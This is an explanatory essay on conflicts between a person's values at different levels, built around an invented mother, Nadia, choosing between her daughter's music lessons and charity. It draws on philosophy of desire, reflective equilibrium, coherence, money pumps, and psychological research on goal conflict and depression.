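# Conflicts between a person's values at different levels, and whether reflective endorsement can resolve them

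## At what levels does a person hold values?

A person's values are the things they treat as worth having, doing or being. A woman may, for example, believe that cruelty is wrong, want a career in medicine, think that her brother behaved badly last Christmas, and wish that she were less ambitious. These attitudes all concern what is good or worth wanting, but they differ in breadth and subject, and they may conflict.

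Philosophers have studied conflicts between a person's values mostly in two areas. Writers on the will ask what happens when a person has a desire she would rather not have, and some of them, following Harry Frankfurt, hold that the desire she approves of on reflection has a special claim to guide her. Writers on ethics ask what to do when a general moral rule clashes with a firm judgment about one case. Their usual answer is some version of reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of revising rules and judgments in light of each other until they agree. Psychologists have built models of how people organise their goals. Writers in all these fields speak of "levels", but they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

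The differences are easier to see in an invented person, Nadia, who has one daughter and an ordinary salary. She accepts the principle that everyone's suffering counts equally in her choices. She also aims to be a devoted parent. Last year she paid for her daughter's music lessons, knowing that the same money would have treated a sick stranger, and she judges that this was right. Yet she wishes she were more moved by strangers' need than she is. It is hard to see how she can hold the principle about suffering and be so sure about the lessons, though few people who know her would notice anything odd.

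### Abstraction, generality and order

One way to order a person's values is by abstraction, from the broadest things they care about down to particular acts. An end is something a person values for itself, such as happiness or justice. A goal is an outcome that realises an end. For someone whose end is her family's happiness, a goal might be a thriving child. A means is something a person values only for what it brings about, as most people value a bus ticket.

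The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) makes much the same distinctions among desires and gives an example of how fine they can be. A drunken reveller wakes a sleeper, who wants to yell at him but holds back. If she holds back so that nobody throws rocks at her window, her restraint is a means. But she may simply want to be civil and tolerant, in which case her restraint is itself a way of realising that end rather than a cause of it.

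In practice, a person can want something both for its own sake and for its results. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he sleeps badly when she is in trouble. *Value systematization*, an essay on how an agent comes to see its older values as cases of a simpler and broader one, uses nearly the same vocabulary but warns that motives do not divide cleanly into these two kinds.

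Values also differ in generality. A principle is a statement of what is right or valuable that covers more than one case. A considered judgment is a moral judgment that a person makes in good conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out Rawls's conditions: the person is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Nadia's verdict on the lessons might fail the last condition, since a mother assessing her own spending has an interest in approving of it. If she reaches the same verdict about parents in her position whom she has never met, that verdict is a fair candidate for a considered judgment. It still concerns only one kind of purchase, so it is much less general than a first principle.

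A desire's order depends on what the desire is about. A first-order desire is for something in the world, such as a snack or a win for one's team. A second-order desire is about which first-order desires to have or act on. The sleeper's urge to yell is first-order, and her desire not to act on that urge is second-order.

A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Lecture notes for a 2010 philosophy course at MIT describe someone who wishes he wanted to give all his money to charity, because such a desire would show him to be an excellent person, but who would think it terrible if he gave the money away. Nadia's wish is close to his. She may want to be more moved so that she will spend her money differently, or she may only want to be less cold, and it is worth asking her which.

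Some writers use "preference" where philosophers use "desire". In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. Their examples are people who would rather not have their racist or sexist instincts, and people with a view about whether long-term goals should take priority over short-term pleasure, and how much they should sacrifice for those goals. The term therefore covers wishes about how to settle a conflict as well as wishes about what to want. There is also no obvious highest level, since Franklin and colleagues suggest that the desire to be consistent in one's ethics is a third-order preference.

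The three scales do not line up, so a person's broad ends, principles and second-order desires do not all belong at the top, with her cravings and errands underneath. The MIT notes use the philosopher Jeanette Kennett's example of someone who wants to want strawberries because liking them would be socially useful. Her desire is second-order, but it is trivial and a means to getting on with people. Considered judgments need not be about particular cases; Rawls held that people have them "at all levels of generality", from single situations up to first principles. The rule "always keep the receipt" covers thousands of cases, but nobody values it for itself. Nadia wants her daughter to be happy for her daughter's own sake, an end that concerns only one child.

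The definition of a higher-order desire doesn't imply that it is deeper or wiser than the desire it is about, though the word "higher" can also suggest this. The strawberry example is evidence against that suggestion.

Nadia's attitudes fall on the scales roughly as follows.

| Nadia's attitude | Abstraction | Generality | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's suffering counts equally in her choices | Broad end | Principle | First |
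| She aims to be a devoted parent | Goal | Many occasions, one child | First |
| Paying for the music lessons was right | Concerns a means | Single case | First |
| She wishes she were more moved by strangers' need | Means or end, depending on why she wishes it | All strangers in need | Second |

Some of these placements are rough. Nadia's acceptance of the principle about suffering is a moral belief, but the scale of order sorts desires. The desire that normally goes with that belief, that there be less suffering, no matter whose, is first-order. Her aim of being a devoted parent is partly an aim to have certain feelings, which would be second-order, but she mainly wants her daughter to be safe, well taught and happy. The payment is a means to the lessons, which she considers part of being a devoted parent.

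### How psychologists model a hierarchy of goals

Psychologists have mainly studied levels that differ in how abstract they are. *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit* describes a typical hierarchy: a person wants to be healthy, so she wants to be in good physical shape, so she plans to do forty push-ups on Wednesday afternoon. Each lower level specifies more about what to do and when. Values, at the top, differ in kind from the goals below them. *Aiming at a Moving Target*, a paper on conflicts between one person's goals, points out that a person never finishes achieving a value such as security and can only use it as a guide in setting goals that she can finish.

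The best-known account of how such a hierarchy works comes from Charles Carver and Michael Scheier. They model the pursuit of a goal as a feedback loop, like a thermostat's. The person senses how things are, compares that with how she wants them to be, acts to shrink the gap, and then senses again. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces this idea back through cybernetics, the study of control systems, to physiology.

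Carver and Scheier arrange these loops in layers, following an earlier scheme by William Powers. The top layer is a sense of the kind of person one wants to be. The layers below it are, in order, values, plans that leave choices to make along the way, and practised sequences of movement that are mostly automatic. A higher loop sets the target for the one below it. For example, Nadia wants to be a devoted parent, so she wants her daughter to learn music. She therefore plans to get her to a lesson every Tuesday, and is now looking for the car keys to carry out that plan. If the teacher cancels, a gap opens at the level of the plan, and Nadia phones to rearrange without thinking about being a devoted parent.

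In Carver and Scheier's model, a person who is steering by a goal at one level also controls everything below it, but not necessarily anything above it. She can therefore work attentively and skillfully at something that damages one of her broader goals, and feel the conflict only later, when she thinks about that goal. The model plausibly explains how Nadia could pay the music teacher in September, thinking about her daughter, and feel no discomfort until the medical charity's appeal arrives in December. It does not help her decide which goal should have taken priority.

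In their action identification theory, Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner approached the same layers through the descriptions people give of their own acts. When Nadia signs the enrolment form, she is moving a pen, signing a form, enrolling her daughter and keeping a promise, and she does each of these by doing the one before. According to Vallacher and Wegner, a person usually has one such description in mind at a time. She moves towards broader descriptions while things go smoothly and returns to narrower ones when they go wrong. If the ink runs out, for example, Nadia briefly thinks of what she is doing as just moving a pen.

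On this account, levels belong to descriptions of an act, not to the act itself, and several broad descriptions of the same act can be true together. When Nadia signed the form, she kept a promise to her daughter and also used resources that would have treated a stranger. She could have signed without thinking of the second description.

Goal-systems theory, which treats goals and means as a network of associations, has terms for this. A means may serve one goal or several, as a mouthwash may both prevent cavities and whiten teeth. *Counterfinality* (Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues, 2018) examines means that serve one goal and harm another, which it calls counterfinal. The music lessons are a clear example, because they serve Nadia's goal of a good life for her daughter but set back her goal of reducing suffering wherever it occurs. She cannot remove the conflict by arranging the lessons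 more cleverly, because she can spend the money only once.

Schumpe and colleagues also found that the more people think a means harms a second goal, the better they think it serves the first. They asked 96 tattooed Americans why they had got a tattoo, how painful it was, and how well it had achieved its purpose. Those who reported more pain rated the tattoo as more effective, with a correlation of 0.42. This correlation doesn't establish that pain produced the rating, since people who cared more about the purpose may have sat for bigger and more painful tattoos. The team therefore ran an experiment in which 49 students read one of two labels for the same mouthwash, describing it as either burning or not burning. Students thought the burning version was more harmful, and the more harmful they thought it was, the more effective they expected it to be. They may just have learned that strong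 antiseptics sting, so Schumpe and colleagues designed a later study around a drawback unrelated to the product's purpose. They report that the effect persisted and depended on people being committed to both goals.

Tattoos and mouthwash are very different from a stranger's illness. But if the effect extends to moral sacrifices, the stranger's loss may make the lessons feel more like devotion to Nadia. Some of her confidence that she did right would then come from the conflict itself.

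### Weakness of will and changes of mind

Nadia's difficulty is easy to confuse with weakness of will, which philosophers traditionally understand as free, intentional action against one's own better judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives Donald Davidson's definition, under which a person is weak-willed in doing one thing if she does it intentionally, believes she could do another thing instead, and judges that the other would be better, all things considered. A man who takes chocolate mousse over dry cereal, while granting that the cereal is healthier, need not be weak-willed, because he may well think the mousse is the better dessert, all things considered.

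Some philosophers have denied that weakness of will ever occurs. R. M. Hare argued that if a person was able to do what she said she ought to do and did not, she never fully judged that she ought to do it. In his view, anyone who claims to have acted against her own judgment either had an irresistible urge or is only repeating what other people think she ought to do. J. L. Austin's example of a diner gives a good reason to doubt this. The diner is offered an ice-cream dessert with one segment for each person at the table, and he takes two, calmly and even with finesse. No urge overpowers him, and he may sincerely believe that he should have taken only one.

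The diner has reached a verdict and acts against it. Nadia acts on her verdict, since she paid for the lessons and thinks paying was right, but that verdict conflicts with a principle she also accepts. Accepting the principle does not make it her better judgment about the lessons, so buying them was not weak. Davidson separated the judgment that some consideration favours an act from the judgment of what is best in light of all the considerations, and Nadia's principle enters her thinking as one reason to send the money elsewhere. She would have fitted Davidson's definition of weakness of will if she had weighed everything, concluded that the stranger should have the money, and then paid the music teacher.

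Richard Holton has proposed a different account of weakness of will. According to *Weakness of will as intention-violation*, he takes the central cases to be failures to act on one's intentions, and he counts giving up an intention as weakness only if the person should have kept it. *What in the world is weakness of will?* treats this account and the traditional one as clearly distinct, even though people who drop their resolutions too easily typically also act against their best judgment. Nadia is not weak-willed on Holton's account either, since she never resolved to give the money away.

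Holton's proviso allows for an honest change of mind, which is also a separate subject. If Nadia had believed in equal concern at twenty and dropped the belief when her daughter was born, her earlier and later views would disagree, but she would not have been in conflict with herself at either time. Franklin and colleagues treat such changes as a separate topic, together with people's preferences about how their preferences form, such as a preference for learning over manipulation. A conflict between levels requires one person to hold the clashing attitudes at the same time. Nadia does hold both, since she would sincerely give both of her answers if a friend asked her about suffering and about the music lessons on the same afternoon.

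## When do values at different levels count as consistent?

A friend who heard Nadia's answers about suffering and about the music lessons might say she was contradicting herself. That charge has a clear meaning for beliefs, which are inconsistent when they cannot all be true. Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality* gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three, so at least one is false.

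Desires do not clash in quite this way, because a desire is neither true nor false. If Nadia wants her daughter to practise every day and the girl doesn't, Nadia is disappointed, but she is mistaken only if she believed that her daughter did. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief succeeds by matching the world, whereas a desire or an intention succeeds when the world comes to match it.

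In *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, Fullhart and Martinez (2023) use this idea to define coherence for all attitudes. On their account, a set of attitudes is coherent if there is a logically possible world in which each attitude succeeds in its own way and the person still has those attitudes and lacks any others she is described as lacking. For desires, the test is whether one possible world could fulfil them all.

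*On essentially conflicting desires* defends much the same test, whether both desires could be satisfied together, over the more obvious one of looking for a desire for something and a desire for its opposite. Wording is a poor guide to conflict. For example, a girl might want to be taller than her brother and also want him to be taller than her. Neither desire is worded as the negation of the other, but they can't both be satisfied.

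Beliefs and desires also differ in what follows from failing the test: a person with inconsistent beliefs must be mistaken about something, while a person with inconsistent desires is only certain to miss out on something. *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, by Feldman and Hazlett, explains this by a difference between truth and goodness. No statement is both true and false, but a holiday in Norway can be good because it is pleasant and bad because it is expensive. Someone who wants to go and also wants not to go may therefore be seeing the holiday accurately. Feldman and Hazlett limit this to what is good in some respect, because two incompatible options cannot both be best.

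Nadia therefore makes no mistake merely by wanting her daughter to have lessons and wanting the same money to pay for a stranger's treatment. She would be in the cook's position if she judged that paying the teacher was best, all things considered, and also that giving to the charity was. Philosophers disagree about whether clashing desires are a fault of some other kind. Fullhart and Martinez define incoherence in a way that includes such desires, and they defend that result. Feldman and Hazlett think such desires are sometimes the right ones to have.

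### Six kinds of conflict

Nadia could be in conflict with herself in at least six ways, and they call for different repairs.

Some values conflict essentially, meaning that no possible world satisfies them together. Suppose Nadia wants every child in the regional music competition to do equally well, and also wants her daughter to win. More money or better luck would not help, because winning means doing better than the other children.

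Other values, such as Nadia's wish for the lessons and her wish to see the stranger treated, conflict only because of the facts. A larger salary would ease the conflict, but as long as any stranger lacks treatment, the money she pays the teacher could go towards treatment instead. If medicine were free, she could have both. *On essentially conflicting desires* argues that essential conflicts are common and no worse for a person than contingent ones like Nadia's. That seems right about the disappointment, which is the same in either case, but a person can at least try to change the facts behind a contingent conflict.

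A person can also hold an end without intending the means she believes necessary. Suppose Nadia intends to give a tenth of her income to the medical charity this year. She believes she will do so only if she now resolves to set up a monthly payment, but she has not resolved to. On Fullhart and Martinez's definition, the problem is that in any world where she still lacks that resolution, either her belief is false or her intention fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, a person can resolve this conflict by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief that the means is necessary.

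This conflict requires a real intention. In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip imagines someone who says that she definitely intends to tell a friend about a partner's infidelity, that the only way to do it is to phone today, and that she doesn't intend to phone. Listeners would think she was joking, because a person who knowingly says this doesn't really intend to tell her friend, though she may still wish to. Similarly, if Nadia only wishes she gave more, she can leave the form unsigned without this kind of incoherence.

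Worsnip builds a general account on such cases. He holds that attitudes are incoherent if anyone fully aware of holding them would be disposed to give at least one up, and if this disposition is part of what it is to have those attitudes. *What (in)coherence is not* (2022) objects that this would make a person incoherent merely for having a single attitude. Fullhart and Martinez object instead that people revise their attitudes because they see that the attitudes cannot all succeed, so the disposition is a useful symptom of incoherence rather than incoherence itself. The symptom still distinguishes some of Nadia's cases. She can be fully aware of her wish for the lessons and her wish to help the stranger and keep both, but she could not easily do the same with her intention to give and her failure to plan for it.

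A person may have a desire she wants not to have. Feldman and Hazlett's example is a recovering addict who still craves the drug, wants not to take it, and judges that not taking it would be best. Nadia's wish to be more moved by strangers concerns a desire that is too weak, but she could easily have an unwanted one too. Perhaps she wants her daughter to outplay the neighbours' children, is ashamed of this desire, and wants to be rid of it. The first desire is about the children and the second is about Nadia herself, but they conflict because the second cannot be fulfilled while she has the first.

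Moral philosophers most often discuss clashes between a principle and a judgment about a case. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) draws its examples from the trolley problem, a family of imaginary cases about sacrificing one person to save several. Someone might accept that we are obligated to save as many lives as possible, but also judge it impermissible to push a man off a bridge to save five others.

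Nadia is less obviously in this position. Her principle is that everyone's suffering counts equally in her choices, and on a mild reading, other things, such as music, can count too. A conflict appears if she reads the principle strictly, as a duty to spend spare money wherever it relieves the most suffering. She knows that the charity would have relieved more, so under that duty she should not have paid for the lessons, but she judges that paying was right. The strict duty, the fact about the charity and her verdict cannot all be correct, so this is the same kind of inconsistency as the cook's. It is easy to miss because no one of the three directly contradicts another.

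The last kind of conflict shows up in a pattern of choices. A choice axiom is a general rule that a set of choices should satisfy. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) sets out six for choices between gambles. The best known is transitivity, which requires anyone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. Worsnip describes a philosopher who violates transitivity when planning his Saturday. He prefers working on his article to volunteering at a homeless shelter, volunteering to watching television, and watching television to working on the article.

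Nadia might do the same with her spare money. She would choose the lessons over the donation when her daughter is beside her. She would choose the donation over a family holiday, because the holiday seems frivolous compared with someone's illness. But she might choose the holiday over the lessons at the end of a hard winter. Each choice is easy to defend by itself, but no ranking of the three options fits all three choices.

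Another of Nielsen and Rehbeck's axioms, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires a person's choice to stay the same when an option they would not have taken is removed. If an expensive summer course on the same brochure makes the lessons look modest, Nadia may pick the lessons while the course is available and the donation once it has sold out. She would then have broken this axiom even though her choices don't form a cycle.

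### Do several ultimate values contradict one another?

The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick came close to saying that a person with more than one ultimate value is inconsistent even before she faces a particular choice. According to *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014), he thought that utilitarianism, which is concerned with everyone's good, and rational egoism, which is concerned with one's own good, were each coherent. But he found no principle above them, and concluded that practical reason contained an "ultimate and fundamental contradiction".

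The two theories contradict each other if each is meant to settle what a person ought to do, all things considered. When her own good and the general good require different acts, the theories give opposite answers, and at most one is right. But someone can care about her own good and about everyone's without believing that either settles every question. If no higher principle decides between them, some of her choices remain undecided, but her values don't contradict each other.

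Even a person with only one value can have conflicting obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* retells the case of Sophie, whom a guard forces to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses, he will have both killed. She has the same reason to save each child, so a single precept gives her two obligations, and she cannot meet both.

Two ultimate values can in fact form one perfectly consistent ranking. The standard method, which London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, set out before offering an alternative, is to give each value a weight and add. Suppose Nadia scores her options out of ten for devotion to her daughter and for relief of suffering. If *w* is the weight she puts on devotion, somewhere between 0 and 1, then

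overall score = *w* × devotion + (1 − *w*) × relief.

The table shows invented scores for three ways of spending the money. The third is to compromise by paying for half a year of lessons, too few for the girl to make much progress, and giving the rest away.

| Option | Devotion | Relief | Overall score if *w* = 0.7 | Overall score if *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the lessons | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
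| Give to the charity | 3 | 10 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Split the money | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With a weight of 0.7 on devotion, Nadia ranks the lessons first, the donation second and the split third. With 0.4, the donation comes first and the lessons last. Either way, each option gets a single score, and a ranking by score can't be circular, so her choices will be transitive. She still has two ultimate values, neither derived from the other. The weights only set a rate of exchange between them. At 0.7, she would give up one point of devotion for anything above two and a third points of relief.

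The weights only have meaning relative to the scales. If Nadia had scored relief out of a hundred, a weight of 0.7 on devotion would describe a much less devoted parent. She could also rank her options consistently without weights, if harshly, by always putting her daughter first and considering strangers only to break ties.

In the comments on *Value systematization*, one reader proposed treating a person with two clashing moral rules as someone who scores each action under both rules and takes the one with the higher total, so that the answer is always well defined. Another replied that the answer then depends on numbers nobody has supplied. It depends on them heavily, because the rules clash in only a small share of the cases they cover. Both points seem correct. The sum proves that two values can be consistent, but a person cannot use it to discover how she weighs one against the other.

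Suppose, then, that Nadia has no weights. London and Mohseni describe the philosopher Isaac Levi's approach, in which she should consider every possible weighting and rule out any option that doesn't score highest under at least one of them. The lessons and the donation tie at 5.8 points when *w* is 0.6. Above 0.6 the lessons score highest, and below it the donation does. The split always scores 5, so it never scores highest, and she can rule it out even though it beats the lessons on relief and the donation on devotion.

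An option wins under any weighting that gives both values some weight if it is at least as good as every other option on both scales and better than each of them on one. If a retired neighbour offered to teach the girl for free, Nadia could accept the lessons and give the money away, scoring 9 and 10. London and Mohseni prove that looking more closely at the existing options has some chance of revealing such an option, unless the person is already certain that there is none.

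If no neighbour appears, Nadia still hasn't settled the choice she cares about, between the lessons and the donation. Levi would have her turn to a further value to decide. She might pick the lessons because she promised them.

If she reached her existing verdict on the lessons by weighing these two values, and her scores are right, then her weight on devotion, *w*, must be above 0.6. That still leaves a wide range. Suppose a summer course costs as much as the lessons but does less for her daughter, scoring 7 for devotion and 1 for relief. It beats the donation only if *w* is above about 0.69, so her confidence about the lessons doesn't settle whether to choose the course over the donation.

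A person may lack weights for several reasons. Levi mentions a lack of time to work them out and the possibility that no uniquely correct rate of exchange exists. London and Mohseni add that some moral views forbid looking for one. Kantians, for example, hold that treating a rational being as having a price violates that being's dignity. More thought could help Nadia if she has been too busy to work out her weights, but not if there is no rate to find.

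### Four standards of consistency

We could judge whether Nadia's values are consistent by any of four standards, each adding a requirement to the ones before it.

The weakest standard of consistency is that some possible world satisfies all of Nadia's values together. It excludes essential conflicts, as well as holding the strict version of her principle alongside her verdict on the lessons. It permits every clash that comes only from the facts. On the mild version of her principle, her wishes for her daughter and for strangers are consistent by this standard, because medicine might have been free. In the actual world, she still has to choose between them and may not know how.

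A more demanding standard also requires her to have a ranking, or a rate of exchange, for cases where her values clash. Feldman and Hazlett discuss Frank Jackson's example of a lecturer who would like wine with dinner but could not mark a set of logic exercises after drinking it. The lecturer seems torn, but Jackson thinks he simply ranks marking first, drinking the wine second and doing neither last, which leaves no inconsistency. Feldman and Hazlett reply that many people wondering whether to have a child both want to and want not to, and have no underlying ranking. If Nadia had no weights for her values, she would fail this standard but pass the weaker one.

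(The two demands are separate, strictly speaking. Nadia could rank her daughter's winning the competition above all the children doing equally well, and so have an order of priority for two wishes that no world could grant together.)

A person can reject her own ranking even if it satisfies every axiom. An addict might rank the drug above everything else and choose it every time, yet wish he were free of the craving. The third standard therefore also requires that the person disown none of her values at any level. Suppose Nadia consistently gives devotion a weight of 0.7 but wishes she were more moved by strangers' need. She fails the standard if she wishes this because she thinks she should spend more on strangers, since she then disapproves of that weight, but she passes if she only wants to be less cold.

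Nadia might approve of both values and of the 0.7 but be unable to say why it is 0.7. The most demanding standard requires her broader values to explain her narrower ones, which is close to what many philosophers mean by coherence. *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* treats the consistency of a moral theory's principles as only one of three conditions for the theory's coherence. Finding general statements that imply Nadia's verdicts wouldn't be enough either, because a long list of all her verdicts would imply each one without explaining any of them.

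She might meet this standard by deciding that people should look after whoever they are best placed to help. Parents are usually best placed to help their own children, which would explain her devotion to hers. A stranger whom nobody nearer can treat would also have a claim on anyone with money to spare. This principle is attractive, but it does not obviously yield 0.7.

Or she might decide that everyone's welfare is what she has cared about all along, and that devoted parenting is one good way to promote it. *Value systematization* warns about such changes. Someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever it is useful. If Nadia came to value devotion only for its results, she could explain when and why it matters, but the lessons would probably have to stop.

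According to the same essay, people rarely feel any need to systematize their taste in food. Similarly, Nadia can prefer the cello to the trumpet without a theory of why, and nobody would think her values defective. It is harder to accept, without such a theory, that her daughter's cello matters more to her than a stranger's illness.

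## What is wrong with inconsistent values, if anything?

Nadia could agree with her friend that her values conflict and still ask why she should do anything about it. Defenders of consistency usually answer that the conflict will leave her worse off, and in one well-known argument she loses money.

### Trading in a circle

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which a person is glad to make, that returns her to where she started with less money. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an early version in 1955. Money pumps work on someone with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A person can form such preferences by ranking some pairs of options by a principle and another pair by a goal.

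Suppose Nadia's employer gives her a £600 credit to spend on one of three things. Option A is a stranger's treatment, option B is counselling for unhappy pupils at her daughter's school, and option C is the music lessons. Her principle that everyone's suffering counts equally puts A above B, because the stranger is very ill, and B above C, because the lessons relieve hardly any suffering. But when she compares A directly with C she thinks of her daughter, and her goal of being a devoted parent puts C first. (Comparing B with C doesn't have this effect, since she regards supporting the school as part of looking after her daughter.)

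She has chosen A and has £100 in her purse. The colleague who runs the scheme charges £5 for each change.

| Trade | Her reason | Option she now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | A | £100 |
| A for C | Her daughter comes first | C | £95 |
| C for B | B relieves more suffering | B | £90 |
| B for A | A relieves more suffering | A | £85 |

After three trades she is back at A and £15 poorer. If she carries on, her money runs out at the twentieth trade and she is left with B, which she thinks is worse than A.

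The argument works only if each preference is worth at least £5 to Nadia and none changes as she trades, though most people would notice something odd by the fourth payment. Somebody must also be willing to offer the trades, and Nadia must consider each offer without thinking about the next.

That last assumption matters a good deal. Suppose she knows that there will be at most three offers and that her first refusal will end them. She can then reason backwards. If she reached the third offer, she would be holding B and would pay to swap it for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and £85, while refusing it would leave her with C and £95. She prefers C to A, so she would refuse. The first offer then amounts to buying C for £5. She accepts it and turns down the second, which avoids the money pump.

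Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that this escape depends on the offers stopping once Nadia refuses. Suppose the colleague makes three offers whatever she says, each time offering the option she prefers to the one she holds. She knows she will accept the last offer. If she holds C at the second offer, swapping will take her to B and then to A, while refusing will leave her with B after the third. She prefers A to B, so she swaps. If she had refused the first offer and still held A, the same kind of reasoning would have taken her to C and then to B. Her first choice is therefore also between ending with A and ending with B, so she accepts. She finishes with A and £85, even though she looked ahead at every step.

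Nadia could have kept her £100 by refusing all three offers. Edward McClennen argued that a rational person can adopt such a plan and stick to it, even when a later step looks unattractive by itself. If he is right, she can avoid the loss without giving up her circular preferences.

One could reply that the trader only makes the problem easier to see. If all three options are available and Nadia must pick one, she will prefer another to whichever she picks. This argument seems better to me because it needs neither a scheming colleague nor a fee, but it shows only that her preferences fail to guide her in that choice.

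Both arguments apply to patterns of choice that break an axiom, here transitivity, so they apply to other kinds of conflict only when those produce such a pattern. If Nadia gives devotion a steady weight of 0.7, she has two ultimate values, but her preferences don't form a circle. Nor do they if she consistently ranks her daughter's victory first and is ashamed of doing so. London and Mohseni also point out that the standard arguments for maximising expected utility, including a close relative of the money pump that uses bets, rest on the assumption that a person's values are already settled. Someone still working out what she owes her daughter may do better to stop trading and think about it.

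### Getting in one's own way

A person with inconsistent values can undo her own work even when no one else is involved. Imagine that Nadia pays for her daughter's autumn lessons, reads a charity's appeal in December, cancels the lessons, and sends the charity what is left after the cancellation fee. By Easter she feels she has let her daughter down and enrols her again, and the girl has to relearn what she forgot. Each decision served one of Nadia's ends, but together they achieved less than she would have by sticking with either the lessons or the charity.

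Plato compared a divided soul to a city in civil war, and many philosophers since have thought that a person divided in this way cannot act well. *In Praise of Ambivalence* (2022) calls these philosophers "Unificationists" and traces their view from Plato and Augustine to Harry Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard. They consider ambivalence a failure of agency, partly because they think it stops a person from making up her mind in the way that autonomy requires.

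Michael Bratman has developed this thought for intentions. As Brunero presents the argument in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, a person governs herself only if she has a standpoint, and someone whose intentions on a matter are inconsistent or incoherent has no standpoint on it. Anyone with a reason to govern her own life therefore has a reason to keep her intentions consistent and coherent. Suppose Nadia intends to give away a tenth of her income but won't commit to the only means of doing so. On Bratman's view, it isn't clear where she stands on giving.

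Brunero opposes the argument, and its scope is at least open to doubt. It fits someone who holds an end without intending the means, and someone who tries to act on two conflicting values at once. If Nadia intends both to help every child in the competition do equally well and to help her own daughter win, she will coach her daughter's rivals and then hope they play badly. But once she has decided what to do with the money, her wishes for the lessons and for the stranger don't undermine her actions in this way. To stop defeating her own aims, she needs to make a decision and keep to it, which she can do without giving up or revising either value.

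### What conflict does to people

Being torn may be miserable even for a person who acts decisively. Robert Emmons and Laura King tested this in *Conflict among personal strivings* (1988), the best-known study of the question. In two studies, 88 undergraduates each listed fifteen of their strivings, the things they were typically trying to do, and rated how much these conflicted with one another and how ambivalent they felt about each. As an example of conflict, Emmons and King cite trying to keep one's relationships on an equal footing and trying to dominate other people.

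Students who reported more conflict also reported more negative moods, more depression and more physical complaints, and had visited the health centre more often over the past year. In a third study, Emmons and King sampled students' thoughts and activities at random moments over three weeks. The students were less likely to act on strivings that conflicted with their other strivings, but spent more time thinking about them.

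Iszard (2021), in *The Role of Inter-goal Conflict in Depressive Symptomatology*, reviewed ten studies, with 1,437 participants in all, that measured both goal conflict and depressive symptoms. Six of them reported a simple correlation taken at one time:

| Participants | Year | Correlation of goal conflict with depression |
|---|---|---|
| 40 students, United States | 1988 | 0.34 |
| 224 students and other adults, United Kingdom | 1988 | 0.18 |
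| 227 adults, United States | 1996 | 0.21 |
| 80 students, United States | 1998 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| 139 psychotherapy patients and controls, Austria | 2000 | 0.28 |
| 77 patients with depression and controls, Germany | 2007 | 0.43 |

The first row is from Emmons and King. A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in conflict are associated with about 12 per cent of the variation in depression scores, and most of the other correlations are weaker. The direction of the results matches a 2017 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) by Gray, Ozer and Rosenthal. Iszard cites this meta-analysis and an earlier review as finding that people with more goal conflict score higher on depression and negative mood and lower on measures of how well they function.

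None of these correlations shows that conflict makes people depressed. Depression might make a person see conflict among goals she would otherwise think compatible, or a shortage of time and money might cause both. Studies that follow people over time can help separate these possibilities, but only a few exist and they disagree. When Emmons and King followed 51 students for a year, conflict correlated with later depression at only 0.19, which could easily be chance in so small a group. They had not measured depression at the start, so even a higher correlation would not have shown that anyone got worse. Moberly and Dickson studied 210 students and found that conflict correlated with depression at the start but did not predict any change in depression over the next month.

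Boudreaux and Ozer got a different result. Among their 180 students, those with more conflict at the start had more depressive symptoms later, even after allowing for their initial depression and anxiety. The effect was small (a standardised coefficient of 0.15) and only just reached the usual threshold for significance. Iszard rates this study as one of the two best in the review, yet concludes that no longitudinal study supports a causal link. That seems too strong, since one good study found weak evidence of such a link and another found none.

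Depressed people may also rate everything about their goals more gloomily. Moberly and Dickson thought this unlikely, because the more depressed students in their sample did not report that their goals helped one another any less. Measurement is a more serious problem. Iszard reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the two main ways of assessing goal conflict, one based on goals people list themselves and the other on concepts the researcher supplies. The two can hardly be measuring the same thing, so an average over both is hard to interpret.

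Results for happiness are weaker still. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Does Goal Conflict Necessarily Undermine Wellbeing?*, surveyed 846 Chinese university students and found a correlation of only −0.07 between goal conflict and life satisfaction. Students with more conflict had more mixed emotions, and students with more mixed emotions were less satisfied. When the researchers controlled for mixed emotions, they detected no separate link between conflict and satisfaction. They surveyed the students only once, so they can't show which came first, but the results suggest that a person who isn't upset by a conflict may lose little by having it.

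Something similar may explain why Kelly, Mansell and Wood (2015), in *Goal conflict and well-being*, judged the evidence of harm weaker for conflict between goals than for either ambivalence about a single goal or the gap between the person one is and the person one wants to be. *The Take Control Course*, which describes a therapy based on William Powers's theory, gives the example of an anxious mother who wants to let her daughter do normal things but also wants to keep her safe, and who is reluctant to let her leave the house. Most parents have both wishes. On this theory, the harm comes when the conflict lasts and the person cannot manage it flexibly.

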